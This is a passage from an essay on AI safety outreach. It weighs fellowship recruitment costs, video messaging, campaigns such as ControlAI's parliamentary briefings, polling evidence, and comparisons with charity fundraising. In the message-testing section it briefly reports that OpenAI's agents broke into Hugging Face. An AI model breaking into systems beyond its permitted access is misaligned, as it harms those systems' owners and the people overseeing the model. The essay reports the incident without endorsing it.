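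This comes to 32 to 123 hours of other people's time for each of the 126 places offered. A fellow who works full time for 12 weeks puts in about 480 hours. A good fellowship can justify the time other people spend on it, but those people get few of the benefits.

Applicants who are repeatedly rejected can lose much more than the hours they spend applying. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025), a recent graduate describes starting to move full-time into AI safety in March 2025 and spending most of the next seven months on applications. The graduate found that beginners had almost no chance of getting the jobs meant for them, and that they were learning to look competent instead of becoming competent. The graduate then stopped applying and started offering specific help to existing projects, and now recommends the same to people who are in a hurry and have savings.

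That advice doesn't suit everyone who answers a call to help. One reader had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees, and made to feel uncommitted if they refused, even though leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Another pointed out that someone who tries lobbying without contacts or experience can do harm.

A third reader blamed the way people are recruited. University groups and introductory reading lists tell young people that hardly anyone works on AI safety and urge them to make it their career, but the same people then receive one rejection after another. This reader wanted recruiters to be honest about job prospects. The graduate who wrote the post agreed, and asked employers to publish past applicant numbers and stop encouraging applicants who had less than a 1% chance. The graduate also suggested a first form that takes under 15 minutes and doesn't ask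 for a CV, since people spend time tailoring one. At MATS, a 15-minute form would have taken the 2,203 applicants about 550 hours in total, compared with 2,200 to 4,400 hours at one to two hours each. But it would also give reviewers less information, so they might reject more people like Hannah, whose experience takes some explaining.

Better rejection letters would cost little. A rejected applicant collected letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all advised applying again, and nearly half suggested BlueDot. Neither suggestion helps someone who has finished every BlueDot course or who applied to the wrong sort of programme. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions of its letter, including one for inviting overqualified applicants to teach and another for directing people to a more suitable track. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invites its best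 unsuccessful applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

Like Zurek, the same applicant proposed that fellowships refer people they narrowly reject to other fellowships, arguing that a fellowship that trusts another's graduates should also trust its judgement of who nearly got in. The applicant wasn't sure that organisations would trust one another enough or that busy hiring managers would do the extra work, and noted that an application doesn't always show which other fellowship would suit someone. Referrals also can't help when every suitable programme is full.

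### What the AI 2027 video left out

A mass audience may also get a misleading account of the risk. In a comment on the video team's review of its first two videos, one reader objected that the AI 2027 video had left out important caveats. The forecast depends heavily on its creators' guesses, and some critics say that the model's structure largely determines the dates it produces, whatever data go in. The forecast also relies on a graph from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and critics have questioned how much that graph can predict. The reader thought viewers would believe that most experts agreed with the scenario, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely that existing approaches would scale up to artificial general intelligence.

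The survey answers may be out of date, and the scenario could turn out to be roughly right about AI progress. The complaint about the video would still be valid, because to decide whether to believe a forecast, viewers need to know that it rests on guesses.

The team's review doesn't discuss the missing caveats. It does list commenters' complaints that the video was "too speculative", "fear-mongering" and too credulous about what AI can do. It also mentions a critic who thought the video didn't make an argument and that the MechaHitler video was better. The team asks technical advisers for feedback and approval before release, which should catch factual errors. But the review also lists "credibility signals", such as citing serious researchers, among the reasons the video did well. If viewers respond to those signals without learning how much the researchers disagree, the video has persuaded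 them partly by making the forecast look more solid than it is.

Adding caveats might lose some viewers, and the team chose a story partly because a new channel hadn't yet earned people's trust. The caveats belong near the beginning, since most viewers leave well before the end. It would take about ten seconds to say that the scenario is a small group's best guess and that many experts expect slower progress.

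Recruits who join for bad reasons may also make bad decisions. If Hannah takes 2027 as a firm date, she might leave her job without savings, or choose a three-month project over a degree that would make her far more useful in 2030. If the date passes without a catastrophe, she may conclude that the whole field misled her. Bergal lists misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences as one way capacity-building can do harm, though she expects most work by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive.

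### Objections to outreach and objections to the pipeline

Misleading messages are a problem with outreach itself. If a video gives viewers a false picture of AI, more fellowships or mentors wouldn't correct it, even if every viewer who applied got a job.

The burden on rejected applicants comes mostly from encouraging people to apply when there are no places for them. A video inviting experienced operations managers to apply for jobs that employers can't fill adds little to it, while one telling a million students to become alignment researchers adds a lot. But a video-maker who knows the places are full shares the responsibility, because the invitation is part of the outreach.

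It is harder to say whether dilution counts against outreach, because strict selection limits dilution but also causes more rejections. A funder who sends more people to MATS has to accept some dilution or more rejections unless the new applicants are unusually good. Forums and local groups have no such selection, so dilution there counts against any outreach that brings people in faster than others can teach them.

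Some recruits will go into capabilities work no matter how many safety jobs exist, because the pay is better or they find the work more interesting. That counts against outreach too, especially outreach that makes powerful AI look exciting. But a shortage of safety jobs probably makes this move into capabilities work more common. Someone who has spent a year learning machine learning and been rejected from three fellowships is much more employable at an AI company than when they started.

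## Outreach meant to change public opinion and policy

The other main reason for addressing a mass audience is to change public opinion and policy. If Hannah sends the AI 2027 video to her father, a retired bus driver, he will never apply for a fellowship, but he votes. If enough voters want the government to control dangerous AI systems, ministers and companies may find it harder to do nothing. This kind of outreach needs no mentors or fellowship places, so a campaign that helps to pass a good law can be worthwhile even if it recruits nobody.

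For the video to lead to a law, Hannah's father has to watch it and come to believe that AI could be dangerous. He has to care about this more than about most other things he wants from politicians, then act on it, such as by writing to his MP or changing his vote. Parliament then has to respond with a measure that actually reduces the risk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should concentrate on how much voters care about AI. When the public ranks an issue low, they argue, lobbyists and officials mostly settle it among themselves, whatever opinions people give in polls. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to favour faster AI development in the United States, because technology companies lobby heavily and the Trump administration is sympathetic to them.

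### Widespread concern, low priority

Most American adults already think AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% held this view and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

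The same people care more about other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters call AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy and 68% for healthcare. AI ranks 11th of 16 issues. The 44% figure probably overstates AI's influence, because voters could call any number of issues very important.

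An earlier survey shows the same gap. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the American public agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Asked why, 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for legal rules. Support depended more on whether people thought existing regulation went far enough. Frightening people further may therefore achieve little. It may do more good to tell people who are already uneasy about AI that Britain still lacks the binding rules its government promised.

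### What the campaigning organisations do

ControlAI has the most detailed record of political results. It wants countries to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and then to agree on international limits like those on nuclear weapons. Its staff brief lawmakers one at a time and ask for their public support. They also work with YouTubers and offer the tool that Siliconversations' viewers used to email politicians.

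*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) covers December 2024 to January 2026. In that period, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers and collaborated on 14 videos with creators who had over 20 million subscribers combined. More than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. ControlAI also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The report gives a team size of fewer than 15 people but no budget.

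*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, examines the British campaign more closely. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on it for 16 months, and nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. If a year of one adviser's work costs $150,000 with overheads, which is only a guess, each signature cost about $4,800, excluding the cost of staff who make videos and run the mailing list.

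The statement these politicians signed is milder than ControlAI's own aim. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but does not call for a ban.

lgonza considers the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, but that depends on whom one counts. Only about half of the 93 Westminster signatories sit in the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, although it had well-connected leaders and a cause that was already popular.

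Emails from the public brought ControlAI very few of its signatories. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, to which lgonza attributes between five and ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the rest came from the briefings, which need no mass audience. The emails may still have helped by making politicians more willing to meet ControlAI or less willing to drop the subject afterwards.

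Mass pressure has worked much better on other issues. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 other organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

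The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from research to campaigning. According to 80,000 Hours, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, spent decades on technical work before deciding that it would not achieve enough in time. They then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its endorsements from a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a former White House security adviser may help to persuade officials who would ignore a YouTube video.

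The Future of Life Institute has also used prominent names. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Such a list makes it harder to dismiss the idea as partisan, but it is little evidence of what any signatory would do to bring about a ban.

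### Do messages change minds?

People's answers shift right after they hear a warning. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their views of AI's effect on society had changed as if they had not. For confidence in testing, the ratio was 37.

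Their answers about humans losing control of AI gave no clear result, although this is one of the dangers campaigners most want people to understand. Some of the change in their answers about testing could have come from the questions rather than the reading, because the questions before and after the reading were different and everyone got them in the same order.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

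| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach a new audience. But an audience that already puts the risk at 50% is very different from the general public, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

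Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on educational material. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because asking people whether a message changed their mind encourages them to say yes. Asking for their views before and after they saw the material would greatly reduce this bias.

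It is also unclear how long such changes last. Hou and colleagues and Kestin and Soares asked their final questions in the same session or on the same evening, but the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people again later. A campaign to influence an election next spring needs many more follow-ups like that, preferably with a comparison group.

A political campaign may not need video. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Video's main advantage for a campaign may be that strangers will choose to watch it.

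### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which subjects would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would lead people to act. Even on jobs, the winning subject, people in the focus groups cared a great deal but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

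More recent tests suggest that warnings about catastrophic risk can work as part of a longer argument. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. The July script supported its warnings with quotes from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the warnings no longer sounded like scaremongering.

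The August script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the break-in, and then catastrophe. That order fits what Trippenbach and colleagues found about which subjects people respond to. However, Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The break-in probably helped, but the other changes may have helped too.

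### Campaigns or incidents

The year's incidents make it difficult to tell what campaigns have achieved, though the polls show little sign that the break-in caused a surge of public concern. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that six in ten registered voters already thought in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly. The 64% in October comes from a different pollster asking a slightly different question, and two polls of 1,000 people can differ by four points by chance alone.

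Concern had been rising before that. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. The first AI in Context videos appeared during those two years, but far more people were using AI and reading about it in the news.

An ordinary poll could not detect the effect of even a very successful video. If ten million American adults watched one and it convinced one in 20 of them, that would be 500,000 people, or about 0.2% of the adult population. This is well below the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people, which is about three percentage points.

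Events can attract attention that campaigners fail to get. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous open letters about AI risk, then rose in August 2025 when news stories linked chatbots to suicides, including a child's.

But incidents don't explain everything, since ControlAI already had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026, six months before the break-in. Most of the people in the August focus groups first learned of the break-in from the script. The break-in made the argument believable, and the campaign brought it to people who had missed the news. Neither would have persuaded them alone, so a funder can't credit the result to just one of the two.

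A funder could still measure the campaign's effect on opinion by promoting a video in a randomly chosen half of a group of constituencies, as in the trial with university towns, and surveying both halves a month later and again after six months. To have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, it would need to survey about 4,200 people in each half.

### Objections to public campaigns

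Some people doubt that public pressure can compete with the industry. lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, who can't introduce a government bill. But in March 2026 one of its supporters, Alex Sobel MP, tabled an amendment drafted with ControlAI's help that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

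Campaigners can reply that a good law would be worth so much that even a small increase in its chance of passing justifies the cost. If a funder values a law at $1 billion, a $2 million campaign breaks even by making it 0.2 percentage points more likely. The arithmetic is right, but nobody can tell whether a campaign has raised the chance by that much, or at all. Without some evidence of progress, such as votes or changes to a bill, a funder could use the same argument to justify almost any campaign.

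A more specific danger is polarisation. If AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party may reverse AI safety laws after the next election. In the Pew survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates call AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Support concentrated in one party can also shrink when that party loses. A British group of environmentally minded Conservative MPs fell from more than 130 members to 49 after the party's defeat in 2024.

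Fear of losing control of AI doesn't follow the same pattern. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in March 2026, 52% of voters, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April, reports that neither party had a clear lead on handling AI. Many Republicans seem to share the fear without making it a voting issue, perhaps partly because a Republican president opposes slowing AI down. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific safeguards more readily than "more regulation", so a careful campaign can probably avoid making this worse.

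Public pressure can also produce the wrong law. In the Pew survey, 61% of voters dislike politicians who support building data centres nearby. A council that blocks one may satisfy those voters while the company builds it elsewhere and trains the same model. Politicians who fear AI don't necessarily want safer systems. At a congressional roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), one member worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force, and he might well vote for systems that refuse less often.

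Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for a specific measure that experts have already drafted, as ControlAI did with the amendment. Transformer quotes a campaigner who argues that present grievances can lead people to worry about existential risk, because someone angry about jobs may also believe in Skynet. Even if that is true, a politician who responds to the anger about jobs might do nothing about existential risk.

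*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. This is evidence against some critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts individuals from current harms. Governments and funders could still neglect one problem for the other, because they have limited money and staff.

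Lastly, Hannah might feel misled if 2027 passes uneventfully, and voters who feel misled by a failed prediction may ignore the next warning, even a better one. A campaign can protect itself by describing what AI systems have already done and avoiding dates. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid a date in their book's title by stating what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence. But people may also tire of a warning that nobody can test until it is too late.

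### One budget, planned both ways

Suppose a British funder has $200,000 to spend on a video. These two invented plans show how its spending might differ depending on whether it wants recruits or political support.

| | For recruits | For political support |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Experienced managers and security engineers | Voters in 20 constituencies with undecided MPs |
| Message | Which jobs employers can't fill, and what the work is like | A recent incident, and a measure that would make the next one less dangerous |
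| Length | 30 minutes | 4 minutes, with a text version |
| Request to viewers | Take a course or book a careers call | Email your MP about a named amendment |
| Production | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Promotion | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Follow-up | $50,000 for careers advice and a workshop | $40,000 for briefing the MPs |
| Measurement | $30,000 for tracking applicants | $40,000 for surveys |

At $40,000 for each counterfactual recruit, the first plan has to produce five. At the crude rate for Rob Miles's channel, one entrant for every 120,000 views, the video needs at least 600,000 views. At the usual price, $30,000 of promotion pays for only about 8,000 complete viewings, so people also have to share the video. The recruits can live anywhere, since Maya could watch it in Toronto and still take a remote operations job.

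A viewer in Toronto does almost nothing for the political plan. The $70,000 buys about 140,000 complete viewings of the short video, or 7,000 in each constituency. If one viewing in 40 leads to an email, as it did for Siliconversations, each MP would get about 175 emails. This estimate is optimistic because Siliconversations' viewers had chosen to watch.

At ControlAI's rate, the 3,500 emails would win over two to four MPs, at $34,000 to $69,000 each including production. If ten of the 20 MPs agree to a briefing and half of those sign, the briefings would win over five, at $8,000 each. A funder who only wants signatures would therefore do better to pay for briefings. The video makes more sense if it gets the funder into meetings that MPs would otherwise refuse, or if an MP needs to see that voters care before taking a risk.

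One video could try to do both jobs, but the requests would compete, and the video that got Siliconversations its emails was only about sending them. The landing page for 80,000 Hours' third video helps people find more context, skills or opportunities. One commenter asked for the page to include things to do besides working in AI safety, which Hannah's father would probably want too.

The second request would be easier to make after viewers have acted on the first. When someone emails their MP, the confirmation page could ask whether they have experience in management or security and link to a course. The page would cost almost nothing, and everyone who saw it would already have shown that they are willing to act.

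## How this differs from causes that mainly need donations

In causes that mainly need money, such as global health, almost everyone a video reaches can contribute something. A £20 donation buys the same number of mosquito nets whoever gives it, and the donor doesn't need a degree, an interview or a mentor. A page that thanks someone for emailing their MP could also ask for £20, and a charity that distributes nets would certainly ask.

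### A thousand donors and a thousand applicants

Suppose a video about malaria persuades 1,000 people to give $500 each to a charity that distributes bed nets. The charity receives $500,000, and as long as some districts still need nets, it can use the last gift about as well as the first.

Suppose a video about AI persuades 1,000 people to apply to a fellowship that has 50 places and already gets 1,000 good applications. The fellowship can choose better people, but it still takes only 50. If its selection is about as accurate as assumed in the MATS calculation, the average quality of its fellows rises by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Donors each spend a few minutes donating, while the applicants spend several thousand hours in total, nearly all of it on applications that fail.

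The $500,000 figure slightly overstates the video's effect, because some of the donors would have given to a similar charity anyway. If the video caused only a third of the giving, it raised about $167,000. But as long as the charity can use more money, one donor's gift doesn't displace another's.

A single applicant can also add more than the 1,000 donors gave. Suppose one of the 1,000 applicants is Priya, who has spent ten years deciding which health projects a government should pay for. She doesn't get a fellowship place, but a foundation notices her and hires her to choose $20 million of AI safety grants a year. If her choices do 5% more good per dollar than those of the person who would otherwise have been hired, she adds the equivalent of $1 million a year, twice what the 1,000 donors gave at $500 each. Over five years that comes to $5 million, as much as 10,000 such donations. She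 adds more if the job would otherwise have stayed empty and the foundation would have left some of the money unspent.

Most videos won't find someone like Priya. A video with a one-in-ten chance of doing so is worth $500,000 on average, the same as the malaria video before any discount, but nine times out of ten it won't find anyone like her.

### Room for more funding

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money a charity can spend without its results per dollar falling below the standard its donors want. Absorptive capacity is the same idea applied to people. If the net charity has $500,000 but needs only $400,000 to cover every district where malaria is common, the last $100,000 goes to places with little malaria or stays unspent. Another thousand donors would then add about as little as another thousand applicants would add to a full fellowship.

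Global health has a great deal of room for more funding, though not in every charity every year. GiveWell researches charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones it finds. Its *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, shows that GiveWell's funding for its four top charities fell from $302 million to $125 million in a year, while its funding for other programmes rose from $95 million to $303 million. GiveWell attributes the fall to what the top charities needed in 2025 and says its view of their quality hasn't meaningfully changed.

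Donations can be moved from a charity that has enough funding to one that needs more, because money can pay for any kind of work. A donor who lets GiveWell choose doesn't need to know which charities have enough. A fellowship can't redirect a rejected interpretability researcher to any open job in the same way, because the researcher would probably lack the skills for a role such as head of payroll.

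Charities can also save donations for later. GiveWell began its 2025 year with $413 million available for grants and plans to start every year with enough to cover that year's grantmaking, so much of what it raises in one year pays for work in the next. By contrast, if a fellowship has no mentors for 1,000 applicants this year, most of them will have found something else to do by the time mentors are available.

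GiveWell still needs people to spend money well. It has 74 full-time researchers and says it spent years building up its research so it could direct much more funding. It made 128 grants in 2025, compared with 55 the year before. It raised $616 million and directed $427 million, a gap partly explained by its policy of funding each year in advance. If donations suddenly grew tenfold, GiveWell would presumably run short of researchers long before every sick child had been helped.

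### How fundraisers estimate what they caused

Fundraising organisations have a standard way to report their results, the giving multiplier. In its simplest form it is

donations × share going to effective charities × share the organisation caused ÷ cost

Suppose an organisation spends $100,000 and its supporters donate $2 million. If 60% of the donations go to effective charities, and a third of that would not have gone there otherwise, the organisation has generated $400,000 in additional donations to effective charities, and its multiplier is 4. Without these two adjustments, the multiplier would be 20.

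Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for life. According to its *2025 Impact evaluation*, the organisation cost its funders $2.3 million in 2025 and generated $16 million of value for effective charities, or about $7 for each dollar spent.

The share of donations that an organisation caused is the hardest number to estimate. Giving What We Can surveys its donors about how much they would have given without it (Whitfield 2025, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*). The surveys implied that it had caused about 37% of the giving by ordinary pledgers and 14% of the giving by pledgers who gave very large amounts. Weighted by how much each group gave, the share for all pledgers was about 33%.

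Many donors didn't answer the survey, so Giving What We Can had to guess how much it had influenced them. It assumed half as much influence as on the people who replied, though Whitfield says there is no strong reason for choosing exactly half. A more cautious estimate assumes a quarter, which lowers the overall share to 26%. The people who did answer may also overstate the organisation's influence, since they like it enough to fill in its survey and can't easily know what they would have done without it.

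Giving What We Can then has to estimate how long people will keep giving. The average pledger donates about $100,000 between signing and retirement, but the organisation counts only $15,000 of this as its own effect, after discounting donations that come later, go to charities it can't identify as effective, or would have been made anyway. Only about 30% of pledgers still record donations on its platform five years after they start. Some of the others may be giving without recording it, but follow-up surveys found little sign that most of them are.

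The same method gave a multiplier of 6 for 2023–2024. When Whitfield replaced every assumption with one a reasonable sceptic would choose, the multiplier fell to 0.9, which would mean the organisation had caused slightly less giving than it cost. The sceptical assumptions are unlikely to all be right, so 0.9 is more a lower bound than a rival estimate. The gap between the two figures still shows how much the estimate depends on judgement, even in a field where everyone agrees on the unit of measurement.

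For 2020–2022 the multiplier had been 30, or $30 for every dollar a funder gave, but it was far lower in 2023. Higher costs and slower growth in pledges caused most of the fall, and changes in method caused some of it.

The multiplier of 7 for 2025 is also an average, and a new dollar might do better or worse. CEARCH, an outside research group that advises donors, estimated a multiplier of about 13 for an additional dollar in 2025, though this is very uncertain. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Whitfield's *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (2026), argued that Giving What We Can should keep spending more until its last dollar causes only about one dollar of giving. Whitfield replied that Giving What We Can aims for at least five dollars. One reason is that the estimate treats all effective charities as equally good, so the multiplier is lower for anyone who cares mainly about one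 cause.

Grilo is right in theory, if the estimate includes everything that matters. But estimates from a single set of data range from 0.9 to 6, so an organisation that kept spending until its measured multiplier reached 1 could easily be losing money for the charities it wants to help.

Without adjustments, GiveWell's ratio of money raised to outreach spending is meaningless as a multiplier. In 2025 GiveWell spent $1.59 million on outreach, including marketing, donor events, its website and public relations firms, and it raised $616 million, or $388 for every dollar of outreach. The outreach budget leaves out GiveWell's staff, who with contractors cost $17.3 million. The total raised includes a $100 million commitment that Coefficient Giving had announced in 2023. It also includes $444 million from returning donors, many of whom presumably came for the research. New donors gave $37 million,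 which is a better figure to compare with a year's outreach, though some of them would have found GiveWell anyway.

### Measurement, delay and half-persuaded people

Fundraisers can at least debate their impact in dollars. Whitfield's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (2025) also gives other fundraisers a shared method, which should make their multipliers easier to compare. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* criticised how rare public cost-effectiveness calculations were in AI safety. It contrasted this with global health and animal charities, which ran randomised trials and checked whether their effects would have happened anyway.

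The two kinds of cause differ most in how well they can estimate what a new donation or recruit achieves. GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives. If all $427 million had gone on saving lives, each would have cost about $5,000 to save, and the true figure is probably lower because some of the money had other purposes. A $500 donation would therefore cover about a tenth of the cost of saving a life. Nobody can make even a rough calculation like this for a year of alignment research. The closest equivalent is the research year in the Center for AI Safety's model, which measures the amount of work done rather than the harm it prevents.

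Fundraisers and recruiters both struggle to work out what would have happened without them, but fundraisers can ask a better question. A donor asked "How much would you have given without us?" can answer in dollars, even if the figure is wrong. Some MATS alumni answered a counterfactual question with "possibly", which can't be turned into an amount.

Fundraising also tends to produce results sooner. Someone who watches a film about malaria can pay for nets the same evening. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and other donors gave $1.57 million to 11 fundraising organisations. Basnak (2025), in *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, expected them to raise more than $6 million within one to two years, after adjustments. Someone who watches a film about AI safety and needs a course, a part-time project and a fellowship before looking for a job may take longer than that to do any useful work.

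Pledges take longer to bring in money. Someone who takes the 10% Pledge at 25 may do most of their giving after 40, if they haven't stopped by then. A commenter on the 2025 evaluation thought that work to reach new people might take more than a year to produce results, so the effect of extra spending in 2026 might not appear until the report published in 2028. Fundraisers who want lifelong commitments therefore face some of the same delay as recruiters, although they can count donations in the meantime.

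The largest difference may be in how much a slightly interested person can contribute. Someone who isn't sure about malaria charities can give $50 instead of $500 and achieve about a tenth as much. But a person with similar doubts about AI safety can't do a tenth of a research job, and if they apply to a fellowship half-heartedly, it turns them down and they contribute nothing.

A weak message can raise a lot of money if it reaches a large audience. If a million people see an appeal and one in a thousand gives $50, the charity gets $50,000 from people who may never think about it again. A recruitment video with the same audience needs to have a large effect on a very small number of people.

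### Fundraisers look for exceptional people too

Small donors are easier to find than researchers, but most of the money comes from larger donors. This is what people gave through GiveWell in 2025.

| Size of donor | Donors | Total given | Share of the total | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 39 | $359.7 million | 72.5% | $9.2 million |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 176 | $39.8 million | 8.0% | $226,000 |
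| $10,000 to $99,999 | 1,927 | $45.1 million | 9.1% | $23,400 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 9,703 | $26.5 million | 5.3% | $2,700 |
| Under $1,000 | 23,253 | $6.0 million | 1.2% | $256 |
| Anonymous | unknown | $18.9 million | 3.8% | unknown |

Two-thirds of the identified donors gave less than $1,000, and together they supplied just over 1% of the money. The average donor in the top row gave as much as 36,000 of these small donors combined. GiveWell's donors of $1 million or more also account for about 87% of the increase in giving, and their number rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2025.

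A fundraiser who looked at this table would probably choose to spend an afternoon with one rich person before making a video for a million people. Rich people are harder to influence, or at least their gifts are harder to take credit for. Using Giving What We Can's shares of 14% and 37%, a fundraiser can claim credit for about $137,000 of a $1 million gift and about $187 of a $500 one. Even after this adjustment, the large gift is worth about 735 small ones.

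Donors' commitment matters as well as their wealth. Pledges produced roughly three-quarters of Giving What We Can's impact in 2023–2024, and more than 90% of that came from the lifetime 10% Pledge rather than the temporary Trial Pledge. The organisation runs pledge booths at effective altruism conferences, where most people already believe in giving effectively. MATS similarly advertised through channels that people in AI safety already used.

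Fundraisers, like recruiters, depend on a few people and try to find them through targeted outreach. But fundraisers have an advantage because wealth is fairly easy to see in advance. For example, they can find out who has just sold a company. A recruiter looking for someone who could start a research organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did with Apollo Research, has to judge from application forms, which predict research ability only moderately well.

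The two kinds of cause also differ in how much they gain from the people who contribute least. GiveWell's 23,253 smallest donors together gave $6 million, enough to save perhaps 1,200 lives at $5,000 each. The 23,253 least suitable applicants to AI safety fellowships would mostly add to the applications that staff have to review.

### What animal charities learned from documentaries

Animal welfare falls between global health and AI safety. Its campaigners want people to eat fewer animal products, which almost anyone can do. They also want donations, staff for their organisations, and pressure on companies and politicians. They have made documentaries for years, and researchers have tested these films much more carefully than videos about AI.

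Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* cites a 2019 survey of vegans in which 21.9% said they had first seriously considered going vegan after a feature-length documentary. This was the most common answer, ahead of conversations with friends, and only 3.4% named a book. In another survey it cites, 56% of people who remembered watching a documentary on animal farming said the film had led them to eat fewer animal products.

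Experimental results were less encouraging. The Humane League, an animal welfare organisation, made a 20-minute film, *Good For Us*, which researchers tested in three randomised trials. Viewers were more likely to intend to eat less meat, but two weeks later they reported eating as much meat as people who hadn't seen the film. One trial used people whose age and background suggested they would be more receptive. According to The Humane League's *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Meat and Animal-Product Consumption*, most of those viewers pledged to cut down on or give up at least one product, but their reported consumption didn't change either.

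The trials were fairly small, relied on what people said they ate and lasted only two weeks. But another study looked at sales data after three well-known documentaries, including *The Game Changers*, and found that people searched Google more for plant-based food without buying more of it. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a summary by a research group that works with animal advocates, also reports that the better-controlled experiments were more likely to find that documentaries made little difference.

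The survey of vegans leaves out everyone who watched the same film and kept eating meat, which makes documentaries look very effective. The surveys of people in AI safety have the same gap, which matters when judging AI videos.

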